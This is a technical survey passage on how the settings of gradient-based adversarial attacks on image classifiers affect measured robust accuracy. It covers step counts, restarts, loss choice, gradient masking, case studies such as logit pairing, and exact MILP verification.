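A program that keeps the best iterate should rank iterates first by whether they are adversarial and then by loss. If it kept only the iterate with the highest cross-entropy, it could discard an adversarial example, because a correctly classified input can have a higher cross-entropy than a misclassified one, as in the earlier three-class example.

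If an attack keeps every success, extending a run also cannot raise measured accuracy, provided the earlier steps stay the same. In Auto-PGD, the earlier steps change with the length of the run because the step-size schedule depends on the total number of iterations.

### The stationarity gap

The stationarity gap measures how much the objective could still rise according to a linear approximation at the current iterate. If x is the iterate and g is the gradient there, the gap is the largest value of g·(x′ − x) over all allowed inputs x′. It is never negative, because choosing x′ = x gives zero. It equals zero exactly when x is first-order stationary.

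For a box of size ε around an original image x₀, let δ = x − x₀ be the current perturbation. Then

g·(x′ − x) = g·(x′ − x₀) − g·δ.

Only the first term on the right depends on x′. It is largest when every pixel of x′ differs from the original by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, which makes the term equal to ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Therefore

gap = ε Σ|gᵢ| − Σ gᵢδᵢ.

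A pixel's contribution to the gap is the size of its gradient times its distance from the limit in the direction of increasing loss. In the earlier two-pixel example, the original values are (0.50, 0.20) and ε = 0.10. If the current iterate is (0.60, 0.18) and the gradient is (2.0, −0.1), the perturbation is (0.10, −0.02) and the gap is 0.210 − 0.202 = 0.008. The first pixel contributes nothing because it is already at its upper limit. The second could still fall by 0.08, which would raise the objective by about 0.008. At the original image, the same gradient would give a gap of 0.21.

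The formula leaves out the valid pixel range, so it overstates the gap when a pixel is too close to black or white to move by the full ε. The exact version uses each pixel's actual limits.

If the objective were concave, the gap would be an upper bound on how far the current value lies below the maximum, but without concavity it gives no such guarantee. In the two-peak example, the gap is 0.71 after one step of the run from 0, which shows that the run has not converged. It is almost zero at the lower peak, just as it would be at the higher one. In the cycle around the lower peak, it alternates between 0.07 and 3.79. A stopping rule that requires a small gap can therefore detect unfinished runs, but not runs that have converged to a poor peak. In a ReLU network, where a peak can lie at a sudden change in slope, the gap may never become small.

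A large gap after many sign steps shows that the gradient changed direction during the run. If a pixel's gradient had kept the same sign and the steps were long enough to cross the box, the pixel would be at its limit and would contribute nothing to the gap. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) makes a similar argument for a one-dimensional input.

### The gap in adversarial training

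Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, used the gap to measure how well PGD solves the search inside adversarial training. They attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with ten PGD steps of size ε/4 and sorted the resulting inputs into 20 groups by gap. As the gap shrank, the groups' average loss rose and their accuracy fell, both roughly linearly.

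In 20 individual runs, the gaps all fell toward zero, while the losses levelled off at widely different values. A tester can therefore use the same gap threshold to judge convergence for every image, but not the same loss value.

Wang and colleagues trained networks with different PGD step sizes, always using 20 steps. Step sizes of ε/2 and ε/4 produced the most robust networks, and the gaps for their training examples were concentrated closer to zero. The distribution of loss was almost the same for every step size. Robustness barely changed when they fixed the step size at ε/6, which is large enough to cross the box in 12 steps, and varied the number of steps from 10 to 40.

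Small gaps were useful mainly late in training. Replacing PGD with the single-step fast gradient sign method for the first 20 of 120 passes through the data made the final network more robust. Wang and colleagues therefore stopped each search when its gap fell below a threshold, which they lowered from 0.5 to zero by pass 100. On a large CIFAR-10 network, this raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from 45.8% with standard adversarial training to 48.7%. Under a 30-step attack with a different loss, the gain was only 0.5 points, from 46.8% to 47.3%. These were the longest attacks in the comparison, so the results don't show how much of the gain would remain under a longer search.

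### Defences tested with too few steps

Some defences looked strong because their designers stopped the search early. Pintor and colleagues cite two flawed evaluations, one that used only 7 PGD steps and another that used only 10.

The 10-step evaluation concerned a group of networks trained to make different errors from one another. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, repeated it on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.01 and strengthened the attack in stages:

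| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 steps of ε/10 | 48% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, repeated three times | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| That attack repeated a few times | 0% |

Ten steps of ε/10 cannot move a pixel across the full width of the box from a random start. Tripling the step size removed this limit and produced the largest single drop. The limit would also explain why, in the original results, starting from the unchanged image often worked better than starting from a random point. Tramèr and colleagues had taken this as a sign that the attacks had not converged.

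Running PGD for more than 250 steps did not lower accuracy below 10%, so the attack passed the doubling test even though the true robust accuracy was zero. Another attack fooled the remaining images by starting from misclassified inputs far outside the box and moving along the boundary between labels toward the original image. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports that its networks' accuracy barely changed between 100 and 1,000 steps or with restarts, and takes this as evidence against gradient masking. The plateau at 10% shows that such stability, though reassuring, does not prove robustness.

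The 7-step case is harder to interpret. The defence, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, which blocks the usual gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reproduced the claimed accuracy of 80% with the designers' attack and reduced it to 30% with its own. Its attacks used between 100 and 10,000 iterations, as needed for convergence, but they also replaced the blocked gradient with a usable approximation, so the 50-point drop does not measure the effect of the number of steps alone.

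Extra steps hardly help against some defences. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a network whose loss jumps after tiny input changes, and the loss kept fluctuating when they raised the number of steps from 40 to 400. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each step, which lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained version to 0.16% in 100 steps, compared with a claimed 50.0%.

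A network can also make the search slower without becoming more robust. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) found this for a defence that had been tested with 20 steps, whose accuracy fell significantly when the attack ran for 100. Athalye and colleagues argue against artificial limits on an attacker's iterations because an adversarial example still counts if it takes ten seconds to find instead of one.

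### Short tests can rank networks wrongly

Too few steps can change which network looks best. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 pretrained image networks, each with a linear classifier for 100 ImageNet classes. The allowed set was a Euclidean ball of radius 0.25, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The paper used five restarts at each of two step sizes and counted an image as surviving if the true class still had a higher logit than the class that was its closest competitor on the original image.

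Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 200 reduced survival from 60.1% to 8.4% for the ViT-B/16 network, but by only 2.0 points for DINO ViT-S/16. Across all 42 networks, survival after 10 steps had almost no rank correlation with the later drop (−0.006).

A quantity called drift predicted the later drop much better. Huang and colleagues define drift as the extra fall in the margin that PGD achieves beyond a single step, divided by the fall that a linear approximation predicts. For example, if the predicted fall is 2.0, and the margin falls by 1.5 after one step and 2.5 after ten, the drift is (2.5 − 1.5) / 2.0 = 0.5. The median drift after 10 steps had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later drop.

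Drift helps a tester decide which networks to run the longer test on. The 10-step test took 2.15 hours of GPU time and the 200-step test took 41.03. Seventeen networks lost at least 20 points in the longer test. If a tester could run it on only 11 networks, choosing those with the highest drift would find 11 of the 17, while choosing those with the highest 10-step survival would find 5. A random choice would find between 4 and 5 on average.

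Even 200 steps were not always enough for an attack to succeed. On five of the networks, Huang and colleagues looked at images where one step fell well short of the linear prediction but later steps made up for it. Among the images in this group on which the 200-step attack had failed, a 500-step attack succeeded on 27.9%.

### What the path of a run reveals

Durgule recorded the loss, gradient and predicted label at every step to see which of them reflect robustness. He trained one small network on ordinary Fashion-MNIST images and two on a mix of ordinary and adversarial images, with ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. For each network, he ran 20 steps from one random start on each of 3,000 test images that the network classified correctly. He measured robust accuracy in separate runs.

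| Network | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with ε = 0.1 | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Trained with ε = 0.2 | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The loss rose quickly for the ordinary network and slowly for the other two, which reached similar average losses of 0.388 and 0.440. Despite their similar losses, the more robust of these two, trained with ε = 0.2, had less consistent gradient directions. At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.198 for this network and 0.758 for the one trained with ε = 0.1.

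The networks differed most clearly in the number of steps before the first wrong label. The ordinary network usually mislabeled the image at the first step. For the network trained with ε = 0.1, the number of steps varied widely, and the network trained with ε = 0.2 labeled many images correctly throughout all 20 steps.

Durgule concludes that similar loss curves can hide large differences in robustness, but his comparison does not fully support this. His curves are for attacks with ε = 0.1, where the two adversarially trained networks differ by only 2.3 points in robust accuracy, so their similarity is unsurprising. The 60-point difference appears at ε = 0.2.

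The study also covers only one data set of simple greyscale images and one network design with two convolutional layers, and it runs PGD for at most 20 steps. Durgule considers 20 steps sufficient because the average loss had levelled off, but it could level off even if some runs were stuck at poor local maxima or cycling.

### Longer runs or more restarts

A tester with a fixed number of gradient evaluations can use them for a few long runs or many short ones. Suppose the budget is B steps per image, each run has T steps, and a run from a random start succeeds with probability p(T). By the restart formula, the probability that all B/T runs fail is

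(1 − p(T))^(B/T).

When a fixed total number of steps is divided among independent runs, the best run length minimizes the probability that every run fails. Suppose the total is 1,000 steps, and 10% of runs succeed at step 50 while the rest never succeed. Then 100 runs of 10 steps never succeed, 20 runs of 50 steps succeed at least once with probability 88%, and one run of 1,000 steps succeeds with probability 10%.

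Doubling the length of a run is generally worthwhile only if it helps more than a second run would. For example, if each run has an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of two runs will succeed 19% of the time, so a single run of twice the length must succeed more often than that.

The evidence favours making runs long enough before adding restarts. When Tramèr and colleagues repeated a 10-step evaluation with longer runs, accuracy fell from 26% to 10%, and adding restarts lowered it only to 7%. But once runs are long enough, restarts can matter more, as they did for the CIFAR-10 network in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*.

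The tester can use different numbers of iterations for different images. A short attack can find the images that are easily fooled, leaving more iterations for the rest. Stopping runs that have entered a cycle frees more iterations for restarts, although these may lower accuracy only slightly. The largest drop in accuracy that Doldo and colleagues measured from restarting was 0.34 points, and it took almost 14 times as many iterations on the images that were never fooled as stopping at each cycle alone. On the two networks where runs rarely entered a cycle, restarting did not lower accuracy.

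## Losses and models that make the search more fragile

More steps and restarts help only if the gradient gives the search a useful direction. This depends on the loss and the network, so settings that estimate one network's robust accuracy to within one percentage point can be off by more than 60 points on another.

### How the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

The cross-entropy loss for true class y equals −z_y + log Σ exp(z_j). Its gradient with respect to the input, after using the fact that the probabilities sum to 1, is

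∇CE = Σ pᵢ (∇zᵢ − ∇z_y), summed over the wrong classes i.

The gradient therefore moves the search toward each wrong class with a weight equal to that class's probability. When the true class has a probability near 1, these weights are all near zero. With two classes, if the true class's logit is larger by m, the wrong class's weight is 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is 0.12 for m = 2, about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for m = 20 and about 10⁻⁸⁷ for m = 200.

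In exact arithmetic, a tiny gradient would work as well as a large one for a sign step, because the step uses only the gradient's sign. But most software stores these values as 32-bit numbers, and the smallest positive one is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Once the logit gap exceeds about 104, the wrong class's probability becomes exactly zero. The gradient is then zero too, so no pixel moves, however many steps the run takes. The search is already impaired at a gap of about 17, where the true class's probability rounds to exactly 1. The term containing ∇z_y then disappears, so the steps still push the wrong logits up but no longer push the true one down.

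Restarts are little help, because random noise in the box hardly changes the logits.

### Rescaling the logits

Multiplying every logit by the same positive constant leaves the network's decisions unchanged, so the same inputs are adversarial. It also multiplies the gaps between logits. A network with a typical gap of 2 is easy to search, but multiplying its logits by 100 gives gaps of 200, and PGD on cross-entropy stops working. Croce and Hein made this argument in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). Such scaling can also arise unintentionally. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) points out that weights can keep growing during training, which can make the gradient vanish.

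Croce and Hein later tested the effect on a CIFAR-10 network from a defence called neural level sets. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 and ran 100 PGD steps on cross-entropy each time. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and the attack was largely ineffective. Dividing the logits alone gave a much more accurate measurement of the network's robustness.

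*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for the same defence. The network classifies 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 79.12% after 100 steps on cross-entropy, but 40.07% after 100 steps on the margin loss. A tester who used only cross-entropy, the most common loss, would therefore have overestimated the network's robustness by 39 percentage points. The defence's designers had reported 43.17%, so they had not made this mistake.

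### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

Croce and Hein proposed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. The difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR loss, is the rescaled margin loss in the earlier comparisons of step sizes. It divides the margin loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎:

DLR = −(z_y − max zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎), with the maximum over the wrong classes i.

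For logits (5, 4, 1) with the first class correct, the DLR loss is −(5 − 4)/(5 − 1) = −0.25. Multiplying the logits by 100 scales the numerator and denominator equally, and adding 7 to each logit changes neither, so the loss stays at −0.25. Adding 7 doesn't change cross-entropy either, but multiplying by 100 reduces it from 0.33 to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which software rounds to zero.

The DLR loss lies between −1 and 0 while the network is correct and is positive only when it is wrong. The loss requires at least three classes. A version that targets a chosen wrong class t puts z_t in the numerator and replaces z₍₃₎ in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits. Without that change to the denominator, the loss would stay at −1 whenever t had the third-highest logit.

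The choice of loss can greatly change a network's measured robustness. In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy under one run of Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and 0.49% under five runs on the DLR loss. Its designers had reported a robust accuracy of 31.4%.

The DLR loss's advantage over the margin loss is less clear. Rescaling the logits multiplies the margin loss's gradient by a constant, which does not affect sign steps unless the scaling is extreme enough to exceed the computer's numerical range. Croce and Hein found that the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than the DLR loss across their 43 networks, and never more than 5 points better. But the margin loss did better by 0.03 to 5.03 points on all 15 CIFAR-10 networks that Yu and colleagues attacked with ε = 8/255. The DLR loss is therefore useful mainly as protection against occasional large failures.

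### Vanishing gradients in ordinary networks

Undefended networks can also have this problem. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. The task is so easy that the networks classified bubbles with almost complete confidence. The researchers then ran 20 PGD steps on 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles.

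For a small convolutional network, the gradient at the first step was zero on all 500 filled bubbles and on none of the blank ones. The average probability of the wrong class was zero for the filled bubbles and about 10⁻²¹ for the blank ones, which a computer can still represent. A larger network, ResNet-20, had zero gradients on all 1,000 images. Training it on a data set that also included borderline marks reduced that number to 179. A two-class variant of the DLR loss, which the researchers describe as a form of the margin loss, restored a usable gradient.

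Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) had already found this failure in conventionally trained image networks, in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, although Mahmood and colleagues believed that all earlier examples came from defences. When an attack failed, Lee and Chandrakasan ran it again with the second most likely class as its target, which makes the loss large even if the network is very confident. On one CIFAR-10 network with ε = 4/255, this lowered accuracy under PGD from 6.26% to 0.10%. Extra computation does not explain the difference, because they gave the ordinary attack enough random restarts to match the total number of attempts.

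Lee and Chandrakasan also tested weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. On another network, correcting for near-zero loss lowered accuracy under PGD by 0.87 points without weight decay and by 0.19 points with it. This fits the explanation that large weights inflate the gaps between logits.

### Forms of gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but the gradients of the network or loss are useless for finding them. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference relied on gradient masking. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. The remedy depends on what is wrong with the gradient.

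An overconfident output can make gradients vanish, as above, and a loss based on differences between logits usually fixes that. Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence processes the input through a long internal loop before classifying it, because they must pass through many repeated operations. Athalye and colleagues avoid this by searching only over inputs that the loop would leave unchanged, so the gradient need not pass through the loop.

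Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because of numerical errors or an operation with jumps, such as rounding. The remedy is to use the real operation to compute the output and a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Even standard components can cause a mild form of this problem. In one of Lee and Chandrakasan's networks, a single step of 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLU units on or off, so the gradient at the starting point no longer described the network exactly. Smoothing these units in the gradient calculation usually changed accuracy under PGD by less than one percentage point.

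Random gradients occur when a defence alters the input or the network at random on every pass, so each gradient reflects only one random draw. An attack can address this by averaging gradients over many draws at each step. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step when attacking the randomised defence ME-Net. Their full set of attacks lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained version of ME-Net to 26.3%, compared with a reported 52.8%.

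A gradient can also be correct and non-zero but lead to one of many poor local maxima. Larger steps, many restarts and a different loss can all help in this case.

Several recent defences have had these problems. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One of them, Hyperprior, looked strong against attacks that used gradients computed through the compressor, but its robust accuracy collapsed when the attack used a smooth approximation instead. A model that produced more realistic reconstructions kept most of its accuracy under the same attacks, so compression was not always just hiding the gradient. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, describes a similar error in tests of diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean the input. Kassis and colleagues found that the usual software computed incorrect gradients through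 the generator.

The same mistake occurs in research on privacy. Model inversion attacks try to reconstruct a network's training data, and some defences change the gradients that the attacker follows. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that researchers had kept testing such defences with fixed attacks and settings. After simple changes, the attacks recovered substantially more private information.

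Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of masking:

- A single-step attack works better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to gradients works better than one with access.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD misses.
- A much larger ε does not make the attack succeed more often.
- The attack still fails on some images when there is no limit on how far it may change them.

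They caution that these signs may not cover every case, and logit pairing provides an example.

### The logit-pairing case

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed adding a penalty to the training loss so that a network gives similar logits to an image and to its adversarial version. The penalty is the squared distance between the two sets of logits, multiplied by a constant. They also proposed two methods that need less computation and no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two randomly chosen training images, which usually belong to different classes. Logit squeezing penalises large logits.

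The main claim in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* concerned ImageNet with ε = 16/255 and attacks that aimed at a chosen wrong class. Accuracy under attack was 3.9% with the paper's version of adversarial training and 27.9% when adversarial logit pairing was added. The attacks took at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each, so they could move a pixel by at most 20/255, less than the box's width of 32/255.

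Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye replied within months in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on the ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. When the attack aimed for a chosen wrong class, it succeeded 98.6% of the time and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Accuracy fell to 0.1% when any wrong class counted as a success. Plots of the loss around test images were sometimes bumpier than for an ordinary network, which would explain why adversarial logit pairing slows the search without making the network more robust.

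The two figures may not describe the same network. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released network but told Engstrom and colleagues that the 27.9% came from other, unreleased networks. Engstrom and colleagues also tested only one network and did not test the two methods that need less computation.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues filled this gap by training their own networks and trying a grid of step sizes and step counts before adding restarts. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images with ε at 76.5 brightness levels, or 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Step sizes are in the same units.

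| Training method | 40 steps of 2.55 | 200 steps of 50 | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The first column uses what were then the standard settings for MNIST. With them, the search overestimated the adversarially trained network's accuracy by at least 7.2 percentage points and the logit-squeezing network's by at least 65.6. Settings that give a reasonably accurate estimate on an adversarially trained network can therefore be almost useless on another network, so showing that they work on the first does not justify using them to test a new defence.

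The difference comes from the shape of the loss. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and found that logit squeezing and clean logit pairing can create many local maxima. They also recorded the final losses of 10,000 runs on single images for a network trained with clean logit pairing. On some images, only a few starting points led to a loss above 2.30. A ten-class network with a loss above that value must be wrong, because it gives the true class a probability below 10% and therefore gives some other class a higher one. With 10,000 restarts, a tester has a 95% chance of finding an adversarial example even if only 0.03% of starts lead to one. The remaining 5.0% for logit squeezing could still include images with rarer successful starts.

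On CIFAR-10, the standard settings made the less robust network look more robust. With ε at 16 levels, ten steps of two levels gave 27.0% accuracy for logit squeezing and 16.0% for adversarial training. With 400 steps of four levels and 100 restarts, accuracy fell to 1.7% for logit squeezing and 6.7% for adversarial training.

Adversarial logit pairing did better than the two methods that need less computation, but its benefit remains uncertain. On MNIST, it scored 0.9 points higher than adversarial training, which is less than the sampling error for 1,000 images. On a smaller version of ImageNet, the accuracy under attack of a network released by Kannan and colleagues fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining gains reflected real robustness or a loss that was still hard to search.

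A common check for gradient masking is whether SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from how the output changes under random perturbations, lowers accuracy further than PGD does. The logit-squeezing network shows how this check can fail. On MNIST, SPSA lowered the network's accuracy to 54.1%, compared with 70.6% under standard PGD, which correctly suggested masking. With larger steps and more iterations, PGD reached 39.0%, so the check no longer indicated masking, although another 34 points of apparent robustness were still false. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) found SPSA weaker than PGD on all but one type of model and took this as confirmation that the others had no gradient masking, but the logit-squeezing result shows that this inference is unsafe.

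### Alternating losses

No single loss works best on every network, so a run can use several in turn. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos divided a 100-step run into two or three equal stages, each with a different loss, and started each stage where the previous one had ended.

They illustrate the benefit with a linear classifier that has two inputs and three classes. They set the radius of the Euclidean ball at 0.4, but the nearest adversarial example in their setup is 0.5 away, so the calculation here uses a radius of 0.6. At the original input, class 2 is 0.55 behind the true class and class 3 is 0.59 behind. As in the earlier linear examples, PGD on the margin loss moves toward the closest wrong class, here class 2, and gets stuck at a margin of −0.09. The cross-entropy gradient depends on both wrong classes.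 Class 3 affects it more because its logit changes faster, and the run finds an adversarial example of that class at the second step. If the run continued on cross-entropy, it would settle at a margin of 0.07, because class 2 would still shift the gradient to one side. Switching to the margin loss raises the final margin to 0.12, the highest in the ball.

Antoniou and colleagues compared the losses on 25 defended networks, starting each attack from the original image and using fixed steps of ε/4. The table shows accuracy under attack for four of the CIFAR-10 networks, each named after the first author of the paper that introduced it.

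| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss | All three in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom | 52.24% | 52.59% | 53.55% | 50.27% |
| Andriushchenko | 47.14% | 46.62% | 47.62% | 44.50% |
| Addepalli | 56.00% | 51.88% | 51.97% | 51.41% |
| Zhang (2020) | 66.67% | 60.40% | 60.59% | 59.69% |

Using all three losses in turn beat the best single loss on all 25 networks. On the 15 CIFAR-10 networks, the average gain was 1.09 points for the same number of steps. Two-stage searches that started with cross-entropy did almost as well, but alternating only between the margin loss and the DLR loss gained essentially nothing. The benefit therefore comes from combining losses that lead the search in different directions.

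Other methods change a single loss gradually. GAMA-PGD adds a term that rewards moving the network's output away from its original value, then reduces that term to zero during the run. The margin decomposition attack uses only one of the two logits in the margin loss for the first half of a run, because one logit can otherwise dominate the gradient. With matching step-size schedules, alternating losses did at least as well as each of these methods on 13 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks, though the differences were usually small.

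### Rescaling the loss at every step

Yu and colleagues keep cross-entropy but rescale the logits before each step. They divide the logits by the gap between the two highest and multiply them by a factor chosen to keep the gradient large. The attack treats this scale as a constant when it computes the gradient. With this rescaling, a gap of 50 is no more likely to make the gradient vanish than a gap of 1.

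The success of the rescaled loss has been attributed to smaller rounding errors. That explains the 39-point drop on the neural level sets network, but probably not the smaller drops on most others. The margin loss also avoids these errors because it uses no exponentials, yet the rescaled loss was stronger on 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks. Rescaling also changes how much weight the search gives each wrong class. With logits (1.0, 0.9, 0.5) and the first class correct, cross-entropy gives the second class 1.5 times as much weight as the third. Dividing the logits by the 0.1 gap between the top two raises this ratio to 55, so the search concentrates on the closest wrong class.

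### Changing the loss or adding computation

On many adversarially trained networks, changing the loss strengthens the attack more than a large increase in computation does. Antoniou and colleagues lowered accuracy by about a point by alternating losses, with no extra computation. When they ran the alternating attack five times instead of once, using a better step-size schedule in both cases, average accuracy on the CIFAR-10 networks fell by only another 0.09 points.

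Yu and colleagues' results show the same pattern. With 100 steps, their rescaled loss came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks, although AutoAttack used at least 4,900 steps. A better loss for a single run was not enough to match AutoAttack on the other network, trained with a method called MMA, which had 47.05% accuracy under the rescaled loss and 39.76% under AutoAttack. It was also not enough on MNIST, where the rescaled loss was up to 3.7 points behind.

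Failed runs can help a tester decide what to change. If many gradient entries are exactly zero, more steps on the same loss are pointless, and the tester should change the loss or rescale the logits. If runs from different starts end at very different losses, as they did with clean logit pairing, larger steps and many restarts are more promising. If they all end at nearly the same loss, another restart will probably repeat the result, so it is better to spend the computation on a different loss or on a separate run for each wrong class, as in MultiTargeted.

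When the network's output changes discontinuously with its input, these losses may all be inadequate. Croce and Hein attacked one such defence, whose designers had reported 52.4% accuracy. Auto-PGD lowered the accuracy to 39.99% with cross-entropy and 32.34% with the targeted DLR loss. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, lowered it to 20.44%. With more queries and ten restarts, Square Attack lowered it to 8.0% on 500 images.

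## Measuring the dependence and the error it causes

A tester can measure how much the settings matter by repeating a search with different settings and recording the outcome for each image. Measuring how far the result is from the true robust accuracy requires an exact search or a certificate, because all the repeated runs can miss the same adversarial examples.

### A measurement protocol

The tester first fixes everything not under study: the network, the images, the allowed set and the loss. Every run should also keep its best iterate.

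The simplest experiment varies one setting at a time. A tester might use 100 steps of ε/4 from a uniform random start as the baseline, then separately try 20 random seeds, step sizes from ε/10 to 2ε, and run lengths from 10 to 1,000 steps. This shows how sensitive the result is to each setting near the baseline, but it can miss good combinations. In the two-peak example, a run from 1.8 with a step size of 0.05 reaches the higher peak. Changing only the step size to 0.15 or only the start to −1.8 sends the run to the lower peak, but a run with both changes reaches the higher one. A tester who varied one setting at a time would conclude that each change hurts the search.

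The tester should therefore also vary the settings jointly. Testing four step sizes with five starts each takes 20 runs per image. A 1,000-step run of fixed-step PGD also gives the results for every shorter length, but Auto-PGD needs a separate run for each length. If testing every combination on the whole test set takes too much compute, the tester can do so on a few hundred images and use only the strongest combinations on the rest.

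Trying many settings on the test images cannot push measured robust accuracy below its true value, because an adversarial example is valid regardless of how the tester found it. But it can distort a comparison if one network or attack gets more tuning than another.

The basic record is a table with a row for each image and a column for each run, showing which runs found an adversarial example. From this table the tester can plot robust accuracy against the number of restarts. Suppose s of the R runs on an image succeeded. If the tester had made only r runs, chosen at random from these R, they would all have failed with probability

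C(R − s, r) / C(R, r),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging this over the images the network classifies correctly, and multiplying by its ordinary accuracy, gives a curve that does not depend on the order of the runs. If one run in 20 succeeded on an image, for instance, a test with five restarts would have missed it 75% of the time. One such curve for each run length shows whether more restarts or more steps would still lower the accuracy.

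The same table makes small differences between settings easier to detect. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, the attack succeeds on 12 only with setting A and on 2 only with setting B. The difference in accuracy is 1 percentage point, with a standard error of about √(12 + 2)/1,000, or 0.37 points. With a separate set of 1,000 images for each setting and accuracies near 50%, the standard error would have been 2.2 points, too large to detect the difference.

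### An average that hides breakable images

Suppose two networks each classify 100 images correctly. For network A, every run finds adversarial examples for the same 30 images, and the other 70 have none. For network B, every run succeeds on 28 images, each run has a 5% chance of succeeding on another 40, and the remaining 32 have no adversarial examples. One run fools 30 images on average in both cases, but the networks differ greatly after more restarts:

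| Restarts | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 70% | 63% |
| 20 | 70% | 46% |
| 100 | 70% | 32% |

Repeating the single-run test with different seeds would barely reveal the problem, because network B's measured accuracy would vary with a standard deviation of only 1.4 points, even though the average is 38 points too high. Comparing the results for each image is more informative. Over five runs, the attack would succeed in some runs and fail in others on about nine images for network B and none for network A.

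These mixed results also help predict how many new images another run would break. If f images have been broken by exactly one of R runs, the estimate is f/R. For network B, f would be about eight after five runs, which predicts 1.6 new images, and the true expected number is 1.5. This applies the Good–Turing idea to images instead of end points, so it works even when every run ends at a different input. It still cannot detect very rare starts that would break an image.

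### Runs that agree and are all wrong

A failed search can only make robust accuracy too high, so error bars over seeds should not be read as scatter around the true value. The best estimate combines all runs, counting an input as broken if any run breaks it, and the spread over seeds is reported separately. If the usual test has five restarts, the tester should measure that spread by repeating the whole five-restart test.

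A small spread shows that the result is stable, but not that it is correct. PGD from the unchanged original image gives the same result every time, whether or not it misses anything. Random starts can agree just as closely, as a network with a planted adversarial example shows. Choose any point c in the box and subtract

K · ReLU(1 − Σ|xᵢ − cᵢ|/ε)

from the true class's logit. This takes only a few extra ReLU units per pixel, because |u| = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u). With a large enough K, the network misclassifies c. The new term is zero, and so is its gradient, wherever the absolute differences from c add up to more than ε. On a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, a uniform random start lands closer than that with probability at most 1 in 3,072 factorial, a number with more than 9,000 digits. Unless a run happens to cross this tiny region, its path is the same as before the change. All the runs then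 agree as well as they did on the original network, and they all miss c.

### How exact search works

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) measured what PGD misses by searching the whole box of allowed inputs for a misclassified one. It expressed this search as a mixed-integer linear program, which is a problem of finding numbers that satisfy linear constraints, where some of the numbers must be 0 or 1.

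The limits on the pixels and the linear layers of the network are already linear constraints. The ReLU units need the 0-or-1 variables. Suppose a unit's input v always lies between l and h, where l is negative and h is positive. Its output y satisfies

y ≥ v, y ≥ 0, y ≤ h·a, y ≤ v − l(1 − a),

where a is 0 or 1. If a = 0, the second and third constraints force y to be 0. If a = 1, the first and fourth force y to equal v. Together they reproduce ReLU exactly.

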